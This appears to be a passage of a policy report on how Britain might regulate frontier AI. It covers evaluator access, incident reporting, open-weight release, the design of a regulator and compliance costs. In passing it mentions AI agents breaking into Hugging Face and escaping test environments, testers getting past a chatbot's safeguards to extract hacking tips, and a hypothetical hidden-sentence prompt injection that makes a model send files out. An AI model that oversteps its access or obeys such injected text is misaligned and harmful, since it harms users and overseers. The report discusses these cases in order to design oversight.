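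The British government has been cautious about making evaluation compulsory. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question from April on whether to require independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks. His point about most systems does little to answer the question, which concerned the few dangerous ones.

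A law would have to define access carefully. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model for two days will learn much less than one who has several weeks and a version without its usual safeguards. The committee would require "meaningful access" for independent evaluators, a principle that needs supporting rules on time, model versions and records.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they evaluate. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. This is one person's account, but it deserves attention because he was describing his own line of work. It resembles the worry that AISI might hesitate to annoy a company that can withdraw access.

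The Californian panel recommended that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their own. Assignment would protect independence more directly than licensing, since an auditor would have less to lose by giving bad news. California has begun to build the necessary institutions. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws, one on independent verification organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. The governor has told agencies to implement both quickly.

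### Duties during internal use

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, so a law that covers only releases would miss much of the danger. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. The AI Act covers these imperfectly because its duties are tied to placing a model on the European market, which makes it less certain how they apply to a model that only its developer uses.

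California addresses internal use directly, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. This duty had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The episode shows that telling a government about a risk is different from controlling it. It would still be unfair to call the law a failure on that basis, because summaries can't keep an agent contained and the break-in was far below what California counts as a catastrophe.

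The law might require a developer to monitor its agents, limit the passwords and systems they can access, and prove that it can stop them. The Californian panel wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. They could do this through regular drills, in which the regulator would name a model without warning and the developer would have to find and stop every running copy within an agreed time. An inspector could check compliance, and the drills would be useful even if nobody knew in advance why a model might need to be stopped.

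The panel would also allow the state to limit the use of AI to design AI. Such a limit would be much more contentious because it would restrict research that has not yet caused harm. It would also be harder to draft, since even a programmer who asks a model to find an error in training code is using AI to help build AI.

### Publication, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company identifies and manages severe risks. In California the company must also follow it. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

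This makes a company's promises enforceable without requiring the government to write them, but the company can still weaken them. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of such a framework, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026, as long as it published the change and its reasons. Publication at least lets outsiders notice such changes, as they did in that case. Companies may also prefer to make vague promises if they can be fined for breaking specific ones. A regulator could prevent some of this by listing questions that every company must answer in its framework.

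The laws differ most visibly on how quickly a developer must report an incident:

| Law or proposal | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours |
| Californian panel | 48 hours |

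A short reporting deadline helps less if the company is slow to discover the incident. OpenAI reportedly took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in. With a deadline of 15 days from discovery, the government might not hear until day 22 after the break-in. A 48-hour deadline would bring this forward to day 9, or to day 2 if the company discovered the break-in immediately. The deadline hardly matters for an incident that stays hidden for three months. This supports Neal Swaelens's point that a reporting duty needs to be paired with a monitoring duty.

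The definition of an incident matters, and California's is narrow. The Commons committee would include near misses, according to SCL. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, but a company that reports them freely will look more dangerous than one that does not. The regulator could reduce this problem by keeping most reports confidential and fining only companies that hide incidents.

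An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework required. For example, an auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it promised before release and whether anyone senior read the results. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, which goes further than California or New York, but there can be no evidence from Illinois before then. Saurous's comment about soft pressure is a reason to settle who chooses and pays the auditors before the first audits begin.

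### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that tests and audits miss. California protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers there must also let these staff raise concerns anonymously and give whoever raised a concern a monthly update on the response. New York has protections too, and the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblowing law to breaches of the Act. The Californian panel would also protect contractors and former employees.

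The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the MPs began on 13 October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. They then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. SCL reports that the former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff quiet. People who leave over safety are not a representative sample of employees, but a regulator could easily check their evidence on contracts by reading the contracts.

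Britain's general whistleblowing law, passed in 1998, protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. An AI researcher who thinks her employer has skipped an important test may struggle to name a legal obligation it has broken. A frontier AI law would help her by creating such an obligation and giving her a regulator who could understand the complaint.

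### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Most of them match duties that already exist elsewhere:

| Gap | What would fill it | Nearest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | A level of acceptable risk, set by ministers | California defines catastrophic risk but not how much of it is acceptable |
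| 2. No statutory power to gain access to models | Compulsory access for AISI or a regulator | The European Commission can demand access in order to evaluate a model |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluation and audit | EU code; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| 4. Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Monitoring, containment and shutdown drills | California's summaries of risk from internal use |
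| 5. No compulsory safety evidence before release | Risk assessment, possibly as a safety case | AI Act; California's transparency reports |
| 6. No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Incident reports | All four laws, though near misses are mostly outside California's definition |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment | A power for the regulator | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw models from the market |
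| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Stronger evidence before open-weight release | Mainly the general duties |
| 9. Poor arrangements for liability and redress | A change in liability law | Mainly ordinary law on negligence and faulty products |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for current and former staff | California, New York, EU |

Two of the gaps fall largely outside developers' duties. The power to stop a model would belong to the regulator, and redress would help people like Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant, whatever Parliament decided about catastrophic risk. The list also has no separate entry for protecting models from theft, which is surprising because theft would undo many of the other safeguards.

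The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches together, one of which is a general statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Developers could not obey such a duty if it were taken literally, for the reasons Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard gave. Parliament solved a similar problem in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The same words in a frontier AI law would let a regulator demand more as safety techniques improved, without making a company liable for harm it had no practical way to prevent.

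The Prime Minister's aims for the G20 cover several of these gaps, but he proposed an international agreement rather than a British statute. The committee had argued that pursuing such an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It also asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, including those on model access, incident reporting and high-risk releases.

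### Open-weight release

The committee's eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the central point that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, or parameters. If AISI finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer can correct it on its own servers, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy already on someone else's computer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily.

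Open-weight release also has benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. Researchers can examine the model without its developer's permission, and a company can adapt it cheaply, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen. An open model is difficult for a foreign government to switch off, unlike the two Anthropic models that British users lost in June 2026.

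How much a restriction would achieve depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Hedlin cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a closed model first shows a dangerous cyber ability in January, an open model may have it between May and August. Criminals could then use it without any developer monitoring them.

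A four-month lag between closed and open models is long enough for controls on closed models to be useful. According to Narayan, the government now fixes known weaknesses in its own systems in about eight days, so early warning from a closed model could let defenders repair many systems before a comparable open model arrived. The warning would help less where organisations repair their systems slowly or not at all. AISI's estimate is for cyber-attack, and the lag may be different for biology, where society can't protect itself by installing an update.

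A developer cannot correct a mistake after releasing a model's weights, so a law could reasonably ask for more evidence before open-weight release than before ordinary release. Testers should remove the model's safeguards and give it some further training, as an attacker would. They should also assess what the release would add to what attackers can already do. If people can already download a model that is equally good at cyber-attack, withholding another one protects nobody. If the model would be the first with that ability that people could download, the developer could sell access to it for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results were reassuring.

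If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could all pass this comparison with existing models and still add up to a large increase in risk. A capability threshold would prevent that, because it would not change when another developer released a more capable model. But it would also stop a cautious developer from releasing a model no more dangerous than its competitors' existing models.

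Any British version of this duty would have limited effect because many developers are foreign. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Parliament could require their developers to test the models before offering them in Britain, and could place conditions on British companies that host or sell them. But it could not stop someone from copying a model file that is available in other countries. Some open models can run on a personal device, though others need specialised equipment.

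Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave this part of the market to China. This could help a hospital or small business that wants an open model and is willing to choose a safer one. It would do much less to stop criminals, who could still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

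## Who would enforce the rules alongside existing regulators

AISI has the expertise to test frontier models but no legal powers. Regulators such as the ICO and the FCA have those powers, but their remits don't cover models in general. A frontier law would have to combine testing expertise with legal powers, by turning AISI into a regulator, creating a new regulator, or giving the job to an existing one.

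### The rival proposals

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by researchers at the Tony Blair Institute and several universities, recommended that AISI become an independent statutory body with no enforcement powers. AISI would improve the science of testing and report publicly on whether companies complied. Ministers would clarify or extend the responsibilities of existing regulators, which would then do most of the enforcing. The paper said Britain might eventually need a separate frontier regulator, which would take several years to set up. In the meantime, secretaries of state could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence.

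Giving ministers this power would be quick, but a minister who is trying to persuade a company to build a data centre in Britain has an obvious reason not to fine it. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation required "a sense of statecraft". The institute itself warned against politicising enforcement.

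Ritchie and colleagues propose an independent regulator that would deal only with frontier companies. It would supervise them under broad principles, take enforcement action when necessary, and adapt its rules as the technology changed. AISI would remain a separate source of expertise, much like the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on cyber-security but does not regulate it.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported in November 2026, chose a similar structure, in which a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits that ministers set. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. At present, the company settles such disagreements.

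The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a much broader body. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a single independent regulator that would oversee AI companies, issue codes of practice, impose sanctions and act as the central contact for anyone worried about a use of AI. Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant, would then know where to complain. But a body that received thousands of complaints about recruitment, benefits and insurance might have little time left for the containment of agents in a Californian data centre, which also needs different staff.

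Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed something closer to a coordinator. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in the Lords in November 2023, would create an AI Authority to make sure existing regulators take account of AI and treat it consistently. The Authority would also look for gaps between their responsibilities and accredit independent auditors. The bill leaves offences and fines to later regulations, so it does not settle who could stop a dangerous model. In a Lords debate in June 2026, another peer suggested that a committee of both Houses examine such a bill before its introduction (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

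Parliament could also extend an existing regulator's remit, as it did for online safety. The government proposed a new regulator for online harms in 2019 but later gave the work to Ofcom, which already had lawyers, investigators and experience with large companies. Even so, Ofcom did not begin enforcing the main duties until 2025, mostly because the legislation took so long. Another candidate is the ICO, which, according to IT Pro's *Reports*, told Reuters that it had regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the hacking incidents. However, the ICO's expertise is in personal data, and a model can be dangerous even if it uses no personal data.

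If Parliament passes only a narrow law, a small regulator for frontier developers seems more suitable than a single authority for all AI. It could start as a division of Ofcom to save time, provided it had its own budget and a director whose main job was not online safety.

### Whether powers would cost AISI its access

The Tony Blair Institute opposed making AISI a regulator because it thought companies would stop trusting AISI. According to the Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extract hacking tips. They share such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. If every finding could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers might want to read each message before an engineer sent it. The company might also provide only the access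 the law required.

This argument is plausible, but the institute's paper offers little direct evidence for it. People from Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the paper, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. The argument could still be right, but AI companies have an interest in a tester that cannot fine them, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

AISI's access to new models was interrupted in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies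 had examined them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

AISI therefore lost access even though it had no regulatory powers. Staying out of regulation does not guarantee access, but little can be inferred about how the companies would have reacted to a stronger AISI, because the American government's reason had nothing to do with AISI's status. An administration that did not want Britain to see the models first would probably object even more to a British regulator of American companies. Ritchie and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 as a further reason to keep AISI separate.

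The ICO's experience is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI and Anthropic talk to it regularly even though it can fine them. But answering questions about personal data is easier than handing over an unreleased model, so this does not show that they would share such models with a regulator that could fine them.

AISI is a government body, so it is not formally independent of ministers. The Tony Blair Institute recalled that the government had promised to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, which made the centre less effective. AISI also depends on AI companies for access to the models it tests. A legal right to test those models would make it more independent of the companies, whichever body had the power to punish them.

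A law could therefore let the new regulator order a company to give AISI access, while only the regulator could impose fines and suspensions. This would not fully separate AISI from enforcement, since a company fined because of an AISI test would still see AISI as part of the process, whatever its legal role.

The NCSC has dealt with a similar problem by promising not to pass confidential information from organisations to the ICO without their consent, which encourages victims of cyber-attacks to ask for help. If AISI made the same promise without exceptions, a frontier AI developer could keep a dangerous fault from the regulator by refusing consent. Parliament could keep ordinary research findings confidential but require AISI to report any fault above a stated level of severity. Developers would then know in advance which conversations were confidential.

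### The powers and what they need to work

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is the closest existing example of a frontier regulator. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Four months is too short to judge its powers by results, because a disputed case would need an investigation, a decision and probably a court ruling. The Act still shows in some detail what European legislators thought such a regulator would need.

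A regulator's mildest power is to demand information, such as the records of what an agent did during a test. It can use this power only if it knows that the model exists, which is a good reason to require companies to give notice of training. The regulator must also be able to punish false answers, and the AI Act allows fines for replies that are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. But penalties cannot make a company reveal something it has not noticed. OpenAI could not have told any regulator that its agents had broken into Hugging Face for about a week in July, because it did not yet know.

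Inspectors could learn more by entering a developer's offices and testing its models. Entry is of limited use when most of the engineers and computers are in California, so remote access to the model matters more. Testers would need the right version, enough computing time and secure equipment. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. A competent evaluation need not take months. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The Indian Express, though it may have had the model for longer.

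A regulator without enough testers could instead make the company pay for independent verification. British financial regulators already do this through "skilled person" reviews, in which an outside expert examines a firm and reports to the regulator. The FCA can choose the expert itself, which would reduce the soft pressure on auditors to please AI companies. But this requires enough experts to choose from. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Britain's whole AI assurance industry employs 12,500 people, and probably few of them could test a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for sensitive work and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the assurance firms that meet them.

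Fines have to be large enough to matter to the company. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier law. The large laboratory in the earlier comparison of thresholds, with yearly revenue of $20 billion, takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same laboratory could be fined up to $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

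The Tony Blair Institute doubted that fines did much to change companies' behaviour. It mentioned other penalties, such as withholding government contracts or access to British resources like UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. Losing a contract could hurt a company and, unlike a fine, would not require the government to collect money from a company abroad. Excluding a company from UK Biobank might mainly punish medical researchers who had nothing to do with the offence.

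Delaying a release is a stronger measure, and it also puts the regulator under time pressure. The law would have to require developers to give notice, set a deadline for the regulator's decision and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. For example, a developer could submit its safety case 30 days before release and go ahead on day 31 unless the regulator had given written reasons to wait. This would protect companies from a slow regulator, but an understaffed one would let through models it had not examined. If silence meant refusal instead, an understaffed regulator would stop harmless products. The AI Act has no general approval stage, so this choice does not arise, although the Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

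The strongest power is to suspend a service that people already use. SCL reports that the Commons committee would also let the regulator pause high-risk training and testing. A suspension order would work only if the developer could disable a particular version for British customers, which is another reason to require shutdown drills. A smaller step would often be enough, such as removing the model's internet access or going back to an earlier version. Where that isn't enough, Parliament could let the regulator suspend a model for 14 days on its own authority, with a judge's approval required for anything longer. Ofcom already needs a court order to have an online service blocked.

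Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a "kill switch" like the one the government rejected can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is true if the goal is to stop a model everywhere. Suspending a service to British hospitals and banks is a more modest goal, and a developer that wants to keep those customers has a reason to comply.

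### A fault in a model that banks and hospitals use

Suppose AISI discovers that a sentence hidden in an ordinary document can make a model ignore its instructions and send other files to a stranger. A bank uses the model to read customers' letters, and a hospital uses it to summarise referrals. AISI would tell the developer immediately, as it does now. Under a new law, it would also tell the frontier regulator, which could set a deadline for fixing the fault and demand records showing whether anyone had already exploited it.

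The regulator would also ask which British organisations used the model. The developer would know its direct customers, but many others would have bought the model as part of another company's software. Those software suppliers would have to pass the warning on. Meanwhile, the frontier regulator would alert the existing bodies:

| Body | What it needs to know | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | Which banking uses are exposed, and how to limit the danger | Require banks to stop a use or add human checks |
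| MHRA | Whether any medical device contains the model | Restrict or recall the device |
| ICO | Whether personal data has leaked | Investigate the developer, the bank and the hospital |
| NCSC | The technical details of the attack | Warn organisations and help them detect intruders |

None of these bodies could make the developer fix the model simply because it was dangerous, so that would be the frontier regulator's job. Existing regulation might also leave a gap at the hospital, because a program that only summarises letters may not count as a medical device. The MHRA would then have no authority over it, and the health service would have to tell hospitals what to do itself.

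If the repair took ten days, the regulators might disagree about what to do until then, each with a valid concern about its own sector. The financial regulators could want the model suspended at once, because thieves might use the fault to obtain customers' details. Health officials could reply that staff would have to go back to reading every referral by hand, so some urgent patients would wait longer.

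In this case the bank could stop using the model, and the hospital could keep using it without an internet connection so that the model could not send files to anyone. The frontier regulator would not need to suspend the model to protect these two customers, but it might still have to because thousands of small businesses used the same model and had no sector regulator to warn them. It could exempt hospitals that had disconnected the model from the internet, if the developer could keep the service running for them alone.

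The law should specify in advance which regulator decides. The frontier regulator could make the final decision about the model, after consulting the others within hours, while sector regulators decided on uses and remained free to be stricter. A sector regulator might also need a narrow power to postpone a suspension that would endanger lives or the financial system. There is a precedent in finance, where the Prudential Regulation Authority can order the FCA not to take certain actions that might threaten financial stability. Any postponement should last only a few days, so that a hospital's dependence on a faulty model doesn't become a reason never to turn it off.

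Under EU law, a national authority that cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it, and the Office must reply within 30 days. That is reasonable for an inquiry into a biased recruitment tool, but a bank needs to hear about a security fault the same day. A British law could set a routine deadline for sharing information and a shorter one for emergencies.

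### Coordination, secrecy and staff

Britain's existing Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in 2020, brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to share good practice and avoid duplication. A frontier regulator could join it and agree common guidance with the other members. But the forum cannot give its members orders, and only two of the bodies in the table above, the FCA and the ICO, belong to it. To handle an emergency, the regulators would need a statutory duty to share information and a list of emergency contacts.

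Without coordination, a fault in a model used by both a hospital and a bank could require several separate reports. If the fault exposed patients' records, the hospital would normally have to tell the ICO within 72 hours. It might also have to report a serious attack within 24 hours under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, if that became law. The developer would report to the frontier regulator, and the bank to the financial regulators. A shared form would help, as would a rule that a report to one regulator counts as a report to all the others that need it.

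The investigations can overlap as well. The ICO would investigate whether the developer had protected personal data, and the frontier regulator whether it had tested the model properly, but both might ask for the same records and consider a fine for the same failure. Under competition law, the CMA shares some of its powers with sector regulators, but only one of them can pursue a particular case at a time, and the CMA can take a case over. A similar rule would prevent two fines for the same failure, while leaving the ICO free to act on a separate breach of data protection law.

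Secrecy makes it harder to share information. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Some confidentiality is necessary, because a full description of the fault would teach criminals how to use it and a test report may contain trade secrets. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with sector regulators and the public for clearly defined purposes. In the example, the NCSC would need the technical details, whereas the bank might only need to know which feature to turn off. The regulator could publish the rest after the repair, so that secrecy did not serve only to spare the developer embarrassment.

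Every version of the new regulator would need people whom AI companies also want to hire. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, and an annual budget of about £66 million. In 2024, the government set aside £10 million for other regulators' AI skills. Divided equally among the 14 bodies it asked for plans, that would have been about £700,000 each, enough to employ a few specialists for a year or two.

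A new regulator could make the shortage worse by recruiting from AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. The regulator would do better to hire mainly lawyers, investigators and inspectors, with enough technical staff to question a safety case, and to pay AISI to run most of the tests it needs. Sector regulators could also borrow testers from AISI, which would be cheaper than building a laboratory for each regulator.

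The developers could pay for some of this, as banks and insurers pay for the FCA. If five companies equally shared a sum equal to AISI's present budget, each would owe about £13 million a year. A levy on so few companies would have to be compulsory and fixed for several years at a time. Otherwise, one of them could pressure the regulator by threatening to leave.

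## Costs to innovation and the reach of a medium-sized market

The economic case against a frontier law is that developers would invest elsewhere and release their models later in Britain, while compliance costs would keep out new companies and protect established ones. British ministers have taken the risk to investment seriously. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour may have held back its bill in 2024 for fear of losing investment, particularly from American companies that can easily move. In January 2025 the government replaced the head of the CMA because it thought the regulator's plans for growth were too weak. These decisions indicate what ministers feared, but they aren't evidence that investors would have left.

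Whether a law drives investment away depends partly on which activities it covers. A company can avoid a law that applies only to models trained in British data centres by building its data centre in another country. It gains nothing by closing its London office if the law applies to every developer that sells in Britain. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions the risk that developers will leave California because of its 2025 law, though they would still owe the same duties as long as Californians could use their models.

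### Gains from building AI and from using it

Ritchie and colleagues think the objection about growth is stronger than the argument for regulating only uses, but they reply that most of the economic gains will probably come from using AI, not from developing it. Competition between developers limits their prices, so users may capture most of the value. In one set of field experiments they cite, programmers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. They also cite a Tony Blair Institute prediction that AI could save British public services up to £40 billion a year, and neither gain requires the model to be British.

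The claim about who captures the value rests on economic reasoning, not measurement. It implies that British ministers need to worry less about attracting developers and more about losing access to their products, because a hospital gets no benefit from a model its developer has withheld.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that safeguards would speed up adoption because people will not use AI they do not trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity. It calculates from these that AI could bring up to £38 billion of extra output a year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top of the range, and the bottom would give roughly £12 billion and £120 billion. The estimates cover AI in general, so they do not measure how much of the gain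 depends on a frontier law.

Kanishka Narayan told a committee that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. The Commons committee believes effective protections would give businesses, especially small ones, more confidence, the Society for Computers and Law reports. This is plausible, but neither Narayan nor the committee has compared adoption with and without such a law. British financial firms already rely heavily on AI from outside suppliers, although their own regulators supervise how they use it.

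A shopkeeper considering AI for her invoices probably worries more about mistakes and leaked data than about agents escaping from a test. Clearer liability or better sector rules might do more to reassure her than a law on frontier developers. The trust argument is stronger when it concerns disasters. Ritchie and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which permanently damaged public trust in nuclear power in the United States. A law that prevented one comparable AI accident could protect more adoption than it discouraged, but nobody knows how likely that is.

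### Published estimates of compliance costs

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both repeat an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. Both also put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17 percent estimate comes from a study published in 2021, two years before the European Parliament added general-purpose models to the draft Act, so it is a poor guide to what frontier developers would pay.

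The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the relevant companies. The organisation, which wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation, estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft by the European Parliament. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to run internal evaluations, and that the evaluations would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. It added the price of an outside evaluation, including a second attempt in case the model failed the first, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

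| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost | Total investment in the model | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The shares are so small partly because The Future Society counted the purchase of all the chips and other hardware as investment, on the grounds that raising this capital is the main obstacle for a developer. But a developer can reuse the chips for its next model. If it rented them instead, at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the same compliance work would cost about 15 percent as much as the rental. The Future Society also left out the cost of protecting a model against theft and of any delay to its release.

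The US Commerce Department produced a lower figure for a much narrower duty. Its proposed rule under President Biden's executive order would have required developers of the largest models to report to it every quarter. According to Rinehart (2025), *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. If there were 15, each would need 333 hours and pay some $33,000 a year, at the wage of about $100 an hour that Rinehart gives for lawyers.

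The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called 5,000 hours a serious underestimate. One executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, though her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency. As a rough check, Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. A 2018 review by a federal watchdog found one official paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

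A developer's extra cost also depends on what it already does. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* reviewed the safety policies and model documentation of more than a dozen companies. For most measures in the code's safety section, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It did not assess whether the companies follow their policies, but its findings suggest that a law based on the code would require many large developers to pay for little beyond what they had already promised.

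### The same bill for a small and a large developer

Suppose a law costs every covered developer $5 million per model, an invented figure about five times The Future Society's estimate at 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Assume that it costs $2 an hour to rent. Heim and Koessler's estimate works out at about $1 an hour at that speed, and the final training run of Thomson Reuters' model at no more than $2.43 if it used all 368 chips. For a model of 10^25 FLOP, the rent is then:

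10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rental | $14 million | $140 million |
| Compliance bill of $1 million | 7% | 0.7% |
| Compliance bill of $5 million | 36% | 3.6% |

The rental figures are of the right order of magnitude but may be low. The same method gives $29 million for GPT-4, whose training compute The Future Society put at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who gave only a range of $30 million to $300 million for the cost of training Claude 3.

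Chip rental is only part of what a developer spends. The small firm in the earlier comparison of thresholds had a research budget of $60 million, so the $5 million would be about 8 percent of it. For the large laboratory, with a budget of $10 billion, it would be 0.05 percent. Both shares are smaller than those in the table, but the difference between the two firms is much greater. David Sacks was therefore right that rich companies can absorb such costs more easily. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He judged the heaviest requirements in the EU's draft mostly feasible for big companies, "but that doesn't mean all is well".

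Parliament could avoid most of this unfairness by exempting small developers. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this for an initial bill, and the three American states partly do it. An exempt firm might still have a dangerous model, but AISI could test it at public expense.

For large companies, delay matters far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise the large laboratory's yearly revenue of $20 billion by a tenth. A 30-day wait for approval would cost it about $164 million in sales, or 33 times the compliance bill. Some of those sales might only be delayed, but a month is a long time when the leading developers are so close together. None of the published estimates includes the cost of delay, so ministers can learn something from them about the cost of a reporting law but almost nothing about the cost of a licence.

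### What a British law could reach

The Commons committee describes the American and Chinese companies behind most leading models as outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". That is too pessimistic, since the Treasury has already placed duties on parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A British law could apply to a developer in several ways:

| What the law attaches to | What it could reach | What it would miss |
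|---|---|---|
| Supply to customers in the UK | Any developer that sells here, wherever it trains its models | Developers that leave the market, and models that people download from foreign sites |
| Staff and offices in the UK | Managers, records and research in Britain, such as those of Google DeepMind in London | Companies with no British office, and work they move abroad |
| Data centres in the UK | Training and use of models on those machines, whoever owns the model | The same work in California or China |

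Supply is the most useful of these because it can also give Britain some influence over what a company does abroad. Parliament could, for example, forbid developers from selling any model in Britain unless they reported every escape from their test environments, including those in California. Enforcement would be harder, because a British inspector could not enter a Californian laboratory without the company's consent or help from the American authorities, and a company with no assets in Britain could ignore a fine. The regulator's main threat would be to bar the company from the British market.

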